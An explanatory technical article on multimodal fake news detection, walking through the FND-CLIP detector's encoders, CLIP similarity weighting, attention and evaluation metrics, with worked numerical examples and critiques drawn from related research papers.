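# Multimodal fake news detection with CLIP encoders and cross-modal attention: how it works and where it is weak

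## The task and the basic tools

Multimodal fake news detection automatically classifies online posts as real or fake using both their text and their image. Each kind of input is called a modality. Early detectors analysed only one modality. Researchers began using both because most posts now contain both, and because a deceptive post can pair a genuine photograph with a false story, or accurate text with a doctored picture.

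The detector is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. It takes one text and one image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the post is fake. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2022) introduced FND-CLIP, a compact detector of this type that combines three existing networks (BERT, ResNet and CLIP) in a design simple enough to work through by hand. *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses some newer parts, but its detector also outputs a single probability that the post is fake.

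A post is a pair x = (text, image) with a label y, where y = 1 means fake and y = 0 means real. The network estimates the probability ŷ that the post is fake. Training adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called the cross-entropy, which is −log ŷ for a fake post and −log(1 − ŷ) for a real one. For a fake post, the penalty is 0.11 if ŷ = 0.9 and 2.30 if ŷ = 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The post is classified as fake if ŷ is above a cut-off, commonly 0.5.

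People label the posts using evidence from outside them. For Weibo26, a Chinese dataset of 15,154 posts, Shen and colleagues accepted an original news item as real only if authoritative reports or several reliable sources confirmed it, and as fake only if a debunking or fact-checking record existed. They left out satire and disputed opinion. The detector receives only the post, so it has to estimate the label without this evidence. How feasible that is depends on where in the post the falsehood is.

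### Four kinds of misleading post

The simplest kind of multimodal fake news is a fabricated text with a decorative image. *VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim about "deceased people turning up to vote" next to a picture only loosely related to its theme. The falsehood is entirely in the text. A network may pick up hints in the wording, but proof has to come from outside the post, in this case from voting records. Papadopoulos and colleagues call such posts asymmetric because only one modality misleads, and they point out that a good text-only detector would be enough to catch them.

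An out-of-context pair joins a genuine image to a true text about something else. For example, the VERITE collection pairs an accurate caption about a railway bridge that collapsed in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020 with a photograph of a different collapsed railway bridge, in Chile. Because only the pairing is false, a detector that sees just the image or just the text should do little better than guessing. Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed this on three large sets of artificial out-of-context pairs. Detectors with access to one modality averaged 53.6 percent accuracy from the image and 52.5 percent from the text, where guessing gives 50, while a detector with both reached between 76 and 97 percent. The bridge pair is harder than that range suggests, because the photograph does show a collapsed railway bridge, as the caption describes. To notice the mismatch, a reader must recognise the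 place or trace the photograph.

A miscaptioned image is a genuine photograph with a caption that makes a false claim about it. The same collection has the original Murmansk photograph with a caption that dates the collapse to 2022, during the war between Russia and Ukraine. The caption's wording may contain traces of the falsehood, but the image carries no date. The decisive evidence is again outside the image and caption, in earlier publications of the photograph.

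The remaining kind has an edited or generated image. In *MMMMM*, a study of how posts on X use images to mislead, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) found that posts about athletic rivalries often rely on pictures with fake statistics or invented performance figures. The accompanying text may only repeat what the picture shows. In these posts, the evidence can be in the image itself, as traces left by editing or by a generating program. Such traces don't prove that the news is false. Weibo26 contains pictures that Shen and colleagues generated from the text of real news stories. Three reviewers accepted these pictures as consistent with the facts, and the posts containing them count as real.

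Borenstein and colleagues also recently estimated how common the different mechanisms are. They gathered 26,979 posts with images, in seven languages and from January 2021 to January 2026, to which X users had attached corrections through Community Notes. They then sorted the posts with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). The largest group, with over 7,000 posts, is labeled slanted, meaning that the post identifies the image correctly but draws a misleading conclusion from it. Decorative images and mismatches come next, and mismatches include most out-of-context and miscaptioned cases. Wholly fake images are about as common as edited ones. Slanted posts do not fit neatly into the fourfold division, but they are probably closest to miscaptioned images, because Papadopoulos and colleagues include captions that misrepresent an image's meaning in that category.

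The ranking is more reliable than the exact shares. Two experts judged 79.3 percent of the model's labels correct in a sample, and human annotators agreed on the main mechanism only 65.2 percent of the time. The results also depend on the source of the posts, since mismatches dominate in a comparison set from professional fact-checkers, although Borenstein and colleagues limited that set to posts in which the image played an active part.

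### Encoders and feature vectors

Each of these detectors first converts the post into numbers. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a feature or feature vector. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and the same arithmetic works for vectors of several hundred. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name, but inputs that are alike in some respect get similar vectors, so a small network after the encoder can separate one group of posts from another.

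Training a good encoder from scratch takes far more data than this field has. Politifact, the smallest of the three datasets in the FND-CLIP experiments, has 379 training posts. Detectors therefore use encoders already trained on another task with plentiful data, a stage called pretraining. Developers can then keep the pretrained weights fixed or continue training them on the fake news data, which is called fine-tuning. The pretraining task largely determines which aspects of a post the feature captures.

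For text, the classic choice is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia, using two exercises. In the first, the training program picks 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the network predicts the originals from the context on both sides. The program replaces 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a blank marker, swaps 10 percent for random tokens and leaves 10 percent unchanged, because the marker never appears in the texts on which people later use the network. In the second, the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, as it does in half the cases. The base version of BERT produces 768 numbers for each token, plus a vector of the same length for a special opening position that summarizes the whole text. To fill in blanks well, the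 network must learn grammar, word meaning and a lot about how people write. It also learns some facts, since Wikipedia contains many, but neither exercise trains it to tell true sentences from false ones.

ResNet is the corresponding classic for images. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using 1.28 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. When they increased a plain network from 18 layers to 34, its error rate rose from 27.94 to 28.54 percent. They fixed this with shortcut connections, which make a block of layers with input x output F(x) + x rather than F(x), so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 percent, and much deeper versions became practical, including the 101-layer one in FND-CLIP. To use ResNet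 as an encoder, one removes the final layer, which names the class, and keeps the numbers that fed into it (2,048 in the 101-layer version). These numbers reflect what kind of thing a picture shows; the training did not use information about when or where it was taken.

Both networks now have successors. Shen and colleagues keep CLIP but use RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with more extensive pretraining, and DINOv2, an image encoder trained without class labels.

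### Cosine similarity and CLIP

BERT and ResNet are trained separately, so a text vector from BERT isn't comparable with an image vector from ResNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem with CLIP, which trains a text encoder and an image encoder together. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet so that an image and its own text have vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

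Cosine similarity measures how nearly two directions agree. For a text vector t and an image vector v it is

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|),

where t · v is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |t| is the length of the vector. Take t = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. An image vector (4, −3) would give 0 instead, and one pointing the opposite way from t would give −1. Doubling a vector changes nothing, because only direction counts.

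The training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn from the difference between right and wrong pairings. At each step, the program draws a batch of N image-text pairs, encodes every image and text, and computes the cosine similarity for all N × N possible pairings. N of these are the original pairs, and the other N² − N are wrong. The program then adjusts the weights of both encoders to raise the similarity of the right pairings and lower that of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per step.

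CLIP's training treats each image as a multiple-choice question with N captions as the options. A function called softmax turns the image's N similarities into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each similarity and dividing each result by their total. If the right caption has similarity 0.96 and the only wrong one has 0, the right caption's share is 2.61 / (2.61 + 1), or 72 percent. CLIP first multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which sharpens the contrast; with a factor of 10, the share would exceed 99.9 percent. The penalty is the cross-entropy of the right caption's share. Training also treats each caption as a question with the N images as the options, and averages the two penalties.

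Radford and colleagues chose this matching task for its efficiency. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Switching to matching made learning about four times as efficient as the better of their two word-prediction methods. However, matching presumably requires less detail, because a model can often pick the right caption out of thousands of mostly unrelated ones by identifying only the general subject of the picture.

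### A matching pair can be false

In CLIP's training, an image and a text count as a correct pair if they appeared together on the internet. Radford and colleagues selected the pairs using search terms and did not check whether the text was true, so a miscaptioned photograph in their collection would have counted as a correct example.

Whether a post's image and text match thus does not determine whether the post is true. One post in VERITE shows the grounds of a music festival covered in rubbish and dates the picture to June 2022, after Greta Thunberg spoke there. The photograph is from 2015, so the post is false even though its image and text agree about the festival and the rubbish. Conversely, an accurate report of a budget vote may carry a stock photograph of coins that has little to do with the text. Zhou and colleagues write that authenticity "is not completely correlated with image-text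 correlation". They use similarity to guide how much the network relies on the combined evidence of image and text, and a later part of the network classifies the post.

### Attention

Once a post has become a set of vectors, the detector has to combine them, and attention is a way of learning how much weight each should get. The standard form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It uses a query vector, which represents the information needed, and a key and a value vector for each candidate. The network scores every candidate by how well its key matches the query (the sum of products again, divided by a constant that keeps the scores moderate). Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three image regions would give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output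 would come mostly from the first region. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values along with the rest of the network. If the query comes from the text and the candidates are regions of the image, this is cross-attention. FND-CLIP uses a simpler variant that computes one weight each for the text, the image and their combination.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

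To test a detector, researchers run it on labelled posts that they kept out of the training data and count the four possible outcomes. Suppose the test set has 1,000 posts, 200 of them fake, with these invented results:

| | Verdict: fake | Verdict: real |
|---|---|---|
| Fake post | 120 | 80 |
| Real post | 30 | 770 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (120 + 770) / 1,000 = 0.89. Precision for fake news is the share of "fake" verdicts that are right, 120 / 150 = 0.80, and recall is the share of fake posts that the detector catches, 120 / 200 = 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.96 / 1.40 = 0.69. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging almost everything or almost nothing.

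The accuracy of 0.89 is much higher than the F1 of 0.69 because four fifths of the posts are real. A program that labelled every post real would have an accuracy of 0.80 but detect no fakes, so Zhou et al. and Shen et al. report precision, recall and F1 separately for each class. For real news, the same table gives a precision of 770 / 850 = 0.91, a recall of 770 / 800 = 0.96 and an F1 of 0.93.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fakes but also mislabels more real posts as fake. Shen and colleagues also report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

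## Encoding the post and removing redundant features

FND-CLIP first turns a post into four vectors, two for the text and two for the image. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a post on the Chinese platform Weibo pairs a photograph with text saying that ten people caught a turtle weighing more than 400 kilograms in a river in Huzhou. FND-CLIP classifies the post as fake.

BERT encodes the Chinese text as 768 numbers, and ResNet-101 encodes the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, as 2,048. (Zhou and colleagues give these sizes only as symbols, but the numbers follow from the models they name.) CLIP then encodes the text and the photograph again. FND-CLIP uses the ViT-B/32 version, whose image encoder cuts the resized photograph into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and relates them to one another through attention. It outputs 512 numbers for the image, and CLIP's text encoder outputs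 another 512 for the text. The text encoder was trained mostly on English captions, so it receives a machine translation of the post.

The program then joins these vectors end to end, an operation known as concatenation. It does this three times, to form a text feature, an image feature and a fused feature:

| Feature | Parts | Length | Length after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | BERT (768) + CLIP text (512) | 1,280 | 64 |
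| Image | ResNet (2,048) + CLIP image (512) | 2,560 | 64 |
| Fused | CLIP text (512) + CLIP image (512) | 1,024 | 64 |

The fused feature leaves out the BERT and ResNet vectors because they are not comparable with each other. The text, image and fused features together have 4,864 numbers, but 1,024 of these are repeats, since each CLIP vector appears both in its own modality's feature and in the fused feature. Later stages scale the fused feature by image-text similarity and weight all three features with attention.

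### The case for four encoders

Zhou and colleagues use BERT and ResNet alongside CLIP, although CLIP alone could supply both a text vector and an image vector. They argue that earlier detectors relied too much on a single network to extract both the meaning of a text or picture and its small telltale details, so they divide the work. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so its vectors should retain what a post is about and lose most of the rest, including the tone of the wording and the noise in the image. They write that BERT can better extract emotional features and that ResNet can identify high-frequency noise, meaning fine variation from pixel to pixel that editing may disturb.

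This argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it directly. Its ablations remove either all of CLIP or both BERT and ResNet, so they can show that the encoders complement one another, but not what kind of information each contributes. Studies of the encoders themselves provide better evidence.

*On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on GLUE, a standard set of English language tests. Its CLIP models include ViT-B/32, the one in FND-CLIP. In labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, BERT scored 92.2 percent and CLIP 90.5. The gap was much larger in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, where BERT scored 57.8 and CLIP 30.4 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100. BERT is the larger network, with 110 million weights against 63 million, but size does not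 explain the difference, because a CLIP text encoder with 123 million weights reached 91.5 on sentiment and still only 30.6 on grammar. CLIP therefore loses some information about language, but the loss seems to be mainly in sentence structure, and most of the tone survives.

Scores as high as BERT's 92.2 normally come from fine-tuning, which can bring out information that is hard to reach in the pretrained vector. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) tested models with all weights frozen and no training on the task. On single sentences from film reviews, BERT identified the sentiment correctly 61.8 percent of the time and CLIP 56.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. That is a clearer advantage for BERT, but the two models were tested differently. BERT filled a blank with "good" or "bad". CLIP cannot fill blanks, so its answer was whichever of the two words changed the sentence's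 vector less. Text-only models tested CLIP's way scored from 55.4 to 67.4 percent, so the format may account for part of the gap. In the same study, CLIP had a large advantage on visual knowledge. It identified the typical colour correctly for 84.3 percent of 52 things, and BERT for 35.3 percent.

D'Amico, Napolitano and colleagues (2023), in *PoliTo at MULTI-Fake-DetectiVE*, came closest to testing the division of labour inside FND-CLIP. They adapted the detector to Italian tweets and news articles, using 908 labelled training examples in four classes from "certainly fake" to "certainly real". They suspected that it missed both tone and traces of tampering, so they added an encoder for each. The first, an Italian BERT fine-tuned to recognise sentiment, raised the weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) from 0.537 to 0.552. The second converted the image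 to the frequency domain, which describes how quickly brightness varies across a picture, and raised the score to 0.565.

Adding a sentiment encoder and a frequency branch to BERT and ResNet improved accuracy only slightly. The published accuracies are all consistent with a validation set of 184 posts. If that was its size, the sentiment encoder corrected a net total of one post and the frequency branch corrected five. The frequency result hints that ResNet misses some useful evidence in the images, but the sentiment result is almost no evidence that BERT misses anything useful about tone.

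The image half of the argument has weaker support than the text half. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) examines which properties of a picture CLIP-based detectors use to tell photographs from generated images. The detectors tended to give higher "synthetic" scores to clean, controlled, technically polished pictures and lower scores to pictures taken in messier conditions. CLIP's image vector therefore carries information about how a picture looks as well as what it shows. The paper also reviews earlier work in which CLIP's features separated real from generated images better than features from networks trained on ImageNet classification, as ResNet is. However, it finds that CLIP-based detectors and detectors of low-level traces fail in different ways and so complement each other. That supports pairing CLIP with a noise-sensitive encoder, though a purpose-built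 one would be a more natural choice than ResNet.

Fine-tuning could still turn ResNet into such an encoder, but resizing the images makes this harder. Shrinking a photograph from 1,200 × 1,200 pixels to 224 × 224 leaves one pixel for about every 29 in the original, and the finest variation disappears. Willi and colleagues review an experiment in which image networks trained from scratch failed after resizing had suppressed the high-frequency traces of generated images. By resizing images first, FND-CLIP therefore removes much of the noise that ResNet is supposed to find.

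### Frozen weights, short texts and translation

The paper is inconsistent about whether BERT's weights change during training. Its introduction describes BERT as "fine-tunable". According to the training details, however, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only ResNet and froze BERT and CLIP because these are difficult to train on small datasets. The second account is more specific and includes a reason, so it probably describes the actual experiments.

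Freezing CLIP protects the alignment between its text and image vectors, which further training on a few hundred news posts could easily spoil. The case for freezing BERT is less clear. Freezing prevents its 110 million weights from overfitting the 379 training posts in Politifact, but it also prevents BERT's vector from adapting to the language of fake news, so later layers can use only what general pretraining captured. ResNet-101 is not frozen, although it has more than 40 million weights and could also overfit a small dataset. Zhou and colleagues do not compare freezing these encoders with training them.

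The encoders also limit text length. In FND-CLIP, BERT's input is limited to 300 words, while CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. For texts longer than 50 (presumably words), Zhou and colleagues use T5, a text-generating network, to write a summary, which CLIP then encodes. A summary preserves the general subject, which may be enough for CLIP to measure whether the picture fits. But it can drop a date, a place or a number, and in a miscaptioned image one such detail may be the only thing that is false. If a summary of the Murmansk bridge post left out the year 2022, the text CLIP received would be true. BERT would still receive the date, but the fused feature, which is supposed to represent text and image together, would not contain it.

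For their text-only baselines, D'Amico and colleagues avoided summarizing long texts by splitting them into fixed-length chunks, encoding each chunk and averaging the vectors. Every sentence then contributes to the average, but a single false detail in a long article has only a small effect on it.

Translation also introduces errors. For the turtle post, the English version in the paper begins "I have seen the biggest Wang Ba!", which leaves a colloquial Chinese word for turtle untranslated. It later contains "EssenceEssence", probably a mistranslation of repeated punctuation marks. If CLIP received this version, its text vector represents something slightly different from what Weibo users read. BERT is not affected, because Zhou and colleagues use a BERT pretrained on Chinese for Chinese posts. Translation therefore does less damage to the information about tone, which CLIP was not meant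 to capture. Google can also change its translation service at any time, so another team may be unable to recreate the same inputs. The paper reports no test of how summarising or translating affects the results.

The program discards posts that lack either an image or text. When a post has several images, the program picks one at random, which can miss the only false one. In their image-only baselines, D'Amico and colleagues instead ran the network on every image in a post and averaged the outputs.

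### Encoder choices since 2022

CLIP has remained in use in this field longer than the encoders used alongside it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Network Guided Multimodal Fusion for Fake News Detection*, still use paired CLIP encoders to measure how text and image relate. Shen and colleagues combine CLIP with the newer RoBERTa and DINOv2. Their detector keeps vectors for individual tokens and image regions, as well as one for the whole text and one for the whole image, so later layers can use information about a particular word or part of the picture. FND-CLIP no longer has that detail by the time its features reach the projection heads.

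It is hard to say how much the newer encoders contribute. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the base version of RoBERTa averaged 84.0 on GLUE and BERT averaged 81.9, a moderate gain on general language tasks. There is no comparable figure for the detector of Shen and colleagues, because their ablations remove the whole text or the whole image and never swap a single encoder. Their detector also differs from FND-CLIP in nearly every later stage, so its higher scores on newer benchmarks cannot be attributed to RoBERTa or DINOv2.

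Translation is no longer necessary. Chinese-CLIP, trained on about 200 million Chinese image-text pairs, appeared in late 2022, some months after FND-CLIP, and multilingual versions of CLIP also exist. D'Amico and colleagues adapted FND-CLIP to take Italian text directly. It is not always clear how recent projects handle this. Three of the six datasets Shen and colleagues used are Chinese, but their implementation notes cite the original CLIP and mention neither a Chinese version nor a translation step.

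### Overlap and the projection heads

The concatenated features are long and repetitive. BERT and CLIP encode the same text, so both vectors will reflect that the turtle post is about an animal, a river and a catch. ResNet and CLIP both encode what the photograph shows, and the fused feature consists entirely of copies of other features.

Such overlap is a problem when data are scarce, because each extra number needs its own weights, and a network with more weights can more easily memorise its training posts instead of learning something general. Zhou and colleagues therefore pass each feature through a projection head, a small trained network that, they say, shortens the feature and helps to filter out redundant information. Here, "redundant" information either repeats what other numbers already convey or has nothing to do with whether the post is fake.

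There are three heads with the same structure but separate weights. Each consists of two fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. For the text feature f, the first layer computes

h = W₁f + b₁,

where W₁ is a table of 256 × 1,280 weights and b₁ has 256 constants. The second layer reduces the 256 numbers to 64 in the same way. The text feature thus shrinks by a factor of 20, the image feature by 40 and the fused feature by 16. The three heads together have about 1.3 million weights, most of them in the first layers.

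Batch normalisation puts the outputs on a common scale. For each output position, it takes the values for all posts in the current training batch (64 in FND-CLIP), subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In a batch of four posts with the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A learned factor and constant can then stretch or shift them. The encoders' raw outputs can differ widely in size, and without rescaling the largest numbers could dominate.

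ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which turns the four values into 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. Without a step like this, two successive layers of weighted sums could do no more than a single one. Finally, during training only, dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

Each of the three heads outputs 64 numbers, so the later stages can add the outputs together position by position. The heads would be necessary for this even if redundancy were no concern. Feeding CLIP's vectors in twice makes sense because the text and image heads each receive only one kind of input, while the third, fused head receives both. The fused head can therefore respond to a combination, such as a text about a flood with a picture of a dry street.

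Compression forces a network to discard something, but not necessarily the redundant information. For example, suppose a feature has four numbers, one for tone, two identical ones for topic and one for image noise, and a head reduces it to two. The head could output tone and topic, which removes the duplicate, or it could output topic twice. Training favors whichever version gives better predictions, but nothing coordinates the heads, so the text head and the fused head may well extract the same information.

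The loss does not prevent this, because FND-CLIP trains on cross-entropy alone, which depends only on the predicted probability and the label. (The formula printed in the paper lacks its minus sign, evidently by mistake.) Two sets of weights that give the same predictions have the same loss, however much their features overlap. Zhou and colleagues also use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero but tends to preserve duplicates. In its usual form, the penalty on each weight is its square. A weight of 1 on a single copy of a feature is penalised by 1, whereas weights of 0.5 on each of two identical copies have the same effect on the output and are penalised by only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

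The heads shorten the features, but it is unclear whether they reduce redundancy in practice. The paper doesn't measure redundancy, for instance by computing how strongly the three compressed features correlate, and none of its ablations removes the heads or changes their width.

### Losses that penalise redundancy

Other methods add a loss term that penalizes redundancy. Some use the information bottleneck principle, which is based on mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the input, Z the compressed feature and Y the label, these methods aim to keep the mutual information high between Z and Y and low between Z and X. Z should then retain only the parts of the post that help classify it.

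Mutual information is difficult to estimate directly for long vectors, as *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) points out, so practical systems use a substitute. *OTCR* (2025), a system that extracts information from text accompanied by images, uses a common one. For each position in the compressed vector, its network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a fixed number. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution lies from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1:

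penalty = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A position with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 has a penalty of zero, but it carries no information because its distribution is the same for every input. A position with μ = 2 and σ² = 0.25 has a penalty of 2.32. The total loss is the prediction loss plus the average penalty multiplied by β, which the developer chooses. Keeping information therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the weighted penalty. A duplicate feature adds its own penalty but improves the predictions little. In *OTCR*, the mean and variance of irrelevant positions drift to 0 and 1 during training.

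Rumour and fake news detectors use the same principle. *A Cross-Modal Rumor Detection Scheme via Contrastive Learning* (2025) applies it to image regions to find the smallest set that still matches the text. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026) points out that strong compression in the standard bottleneck can discard a rare but decisive detail. That paper's loss still compresses the feature, but also requires it to capture the narrative a post shares with related posts and preserve what is unique to the post.

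Orthogonality losses address overlap more directly. They typically go with disentangling, in which the network splits each modality's feature into a shared part, for what the modalities have in common, and a specific part, for what only one of them contains. *Enhancing Twitter Bot Detection via Multimodal Invariant Representations* (2024) uses a penalty of this type to keep the parts distinct. Let A be a table of the shared parts for a batch, with one row per user account (it would be one row per post in a fake news detector), and let B be the corresponding table of specific parts. After centring and rescaling the tables, the penalty for this pair is

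L = ‖AᵀB‖²,

which means: multiply each column of A with each column of B entry by entry, add up the products, square each sum and add the squares. Take one column from each table and four rows, and leave out the rescaling. If both columns are (1, 1, −1, −1), the products sum to 4 and the penalty is 16. If the second column is (1, −1, 1, −1), the products cancel and the penalty is 0. Training that minimises this term along with the prediction loss pushes the two parts towards different content.

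*Inconsistent Matters* (2023) reports an ablation of a loss of this kind in rumour detection. Its detector separates what text and image share from what is unique to each, and trains on cross-entropy plus an orthogonal loss. A version trained on cross-entropy alone, as FND-CLIP is, performed worse than the full model. This suggests that an explicit penalty can help a detector, but FND-CLIP lacks the special structure that the penalty acts on here. Better classification also doesn't show that the features overlapped less. The penalty responds only to linear correlation, so it can miss some overlap. For example, if a number takes the values −1, 0 and 1 across three posts, its correlation with its square is zero, even though the number completely determines its square.

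Penalties of this type are still in use. In *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (2026), the total loss is (1 − η) times the cross-entropy plus η times an orthogonality term on the vectors for the concepts the detector uses. Such penalties are not standard, however, and the detector of Shen and colleagues was the best or close to the best on most of its benchmarks without an overlap penalty.

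A model can also remove too much overlap. Agreement between a text and its image is a form of overlap, so a loss that pushed the text and image features apart would weaken the signal that CLIP contributes. Disentangling methods therefore represent shared content separately. Duplicate encodings can also serve as a backup, for example when a poor translation garbles the text for CLIP but BERT has the original. Shen and colleagues use the repetition as evidence. For each text, their detector takes a vector u from RoBERTa and a vector v from CLIP, and passes on both, along with their difference |u − v| and their product at each position. It does the same for the image with DINOv2 and CLIP. The difference is larger at positions where the two encodings disagree, so the later layers can learn whether such disagreement is more common in fake posts.

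## Weighting and combining the features

After the projection heads, FND-CLIP has a text feature, an image feature and a fused feature for both, each made up of 64 numbers. Similarity weighting first shrinks the fused feature when the image and text match poorly. Modality-wise attention then gives each of the three features its own weight, and a small classifier converts the weighted sum into the probability that the post is fake.

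### Similarity weighting

FND-CLIP measures how well a post's text and image match by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, t and v. The paper's equation uses the concatenated text and image features instead. This must be a slip, because a cosine needs two vectors with the same number of entries, and those features have 1,280 and 2,560. The surrounding text refers to CLIP's vectors, and Zhou and colleagues say the same on their project page.

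The program then standardises the cosine, which means expressing it as a distance from the typical value. During training it keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation s of the cosines. It subtracts μ from the post's cosine, divides by s, and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The similarity weight is therefore

w = σ((cos(t, v) − μ) / s),

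and the program multiplies all 64 numbers of the fused feature by w.

Suppose the running mean is 0.25 and the running deviation is 0.05. A post with a cosine of 0.30 is one deviation above the mean, so its weight is σ(1) = 0.73. A cosine of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.50, and a cosine of 0.20 gives 0.27. Although 0.30 and 0.20 are close on a scale from −1 to 1, the fused feature keeps nearly three times as much of its size at 0.30.

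Standardising produces most of this contrast. Without it, the sigmoid would turn 0.30 and 0.20 into nearly equal values, 0.574 and 0.550. *Similarity-Aware Attention Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, by Dong, Lin and colleagues, from the same year as FND-CLIP, applies the sigmoid directly to CLIP's cosine, so its score always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. It fine-tunes CLIP with an additional loss that is lower when real posts have high similarity and fake posts have low similarity. Because of the narrow range, even a real post with a perfect cosine of 1 has a penalty of −log 0.73 = 0.31.

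In FND-CLIP, the weight w measures how well a post's image and text match relative to those of a typical training post. If the running mean were 0.30 rather than 0.25, a post with a cosine of 0.25 would get a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.50. Zhou and colleagues see an advantage in this method because it doesn't require comparing each post with other posts, as contrastive training does. However, a detector applied to a different collection still uses the average match from its training data as the baseline.

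Zhou and colleagues shrink the fused feature because it may be unreliable when the image and text have little to do with each other. For such posts, they expect the tone of the text or the noise in the image to be more useful than the combination. Ma and colleagues later also weight fused CLIP features by a normalised measure of how text and image correlate.

### Modality-wise attention

The similarity weight follows a fixed formula and affects only the fused feature. A second, trainable stage then weights all three features (text, image and fused). Zhou and colleagues adapted this stage from the Squeeze-and-Excitation network, an image classifier that learns how strongly to use each of its internal channels. FND-CLIP treats each of the three features as a channel.

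The module first reduces each feature to one number, the average of its 64 values plus the largest of them. This gives three numbers per post. Two small layers then process them, each with three inputs and three outputs, so that the weight for one feature can depend on the size of the others. A function called GELU follows; it leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. (The description doesn't make clear whether GELU comes after both layers or only between them. The example below assumes the latter, which is the usual arrangement.) Finally, a sigmoid turns the three outputs into the attention weights a_T, a_I and a_F, and the program adds up the weighted features position by position:

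m = a_T · m_T + a_I · m_I + a_F · m_F.

The module has only 18 weights, plus 6 bias terms if its layers include them. It receives only the average and maximum of each feature, so it treats text features of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) identically, although they may represent opposite kinds of evidence. It can therefore respond to a feature's size but not its content. The projection heads can partly compensate because they train together with the module and can learn to output larger numbers when their modality is informative.

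Adding the features also loses some information. The classifier cannot tell from the sum alone whether a large number came from the text or the image, so the three heads have to learn to give each position the same meaning for the verdict. In their Italian version of the detector, D'Amico and colleagues tried joining the features end to end, which gives the classifier separate weights for each one. Weighted F1 on their validation data rose from 0.537 to 0.568. They also tried keeping the sum and adding further squeeze-and-excitation blocks inside each modality to weight the individual encoders, which raised F1 to 0.574. Each change raised accuracy from 0.560 to 0.576, a net gain of three posts if the validation set had 184. These gains are consistent with one weight per modality being too coarse, but they are too small to establish it.

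### A post from cosine to probability

This example shows how the stages work together, using invented numbers and features of length 2 instead of 64. The text feature is (0.9, 0.3), the image feature is (0.2, 0.6) and the fused feature, before weighting, is (0.2, 1.0). In the attention module, the first layer passes its inputs on unchanged, and the second subtracts from each number half the sum of the other two. FND-CLIP's classifier has two layers, with 64 and 2 outputs. The example replaces it with sigmoid(4a − 4b), where a and b are the first and second numbers of the sum. A large a counts towards fake and a large b towards real.

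The table shows this post twice, once with a cosine of 0.30 and once with 0.20, with everything else equal. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for text, image and fused features, in that order.

| Step | Cosine 0.30 | Cosine 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Fused feature after weighting | (0.15, 0.73) | (0.05, 0.27) |
| Average plus maximum | 1.50, 1.00, 1.17 | 1.50, 1.00, 0.43 |
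| After first layer and GELU | 1.40, 0.84, 1.03 | 1.40, 0.84, 0.29 |
| After second layer | 0.47, −0.37, −0.09 | 0.84, 0.00, −0.83 |
| Attention weights | 0.61, 0.41, 0.48 | 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | (0.70, 0.78) | (0.74, 0.59) |
| Probability of fake | 0.43 | 0.65 |

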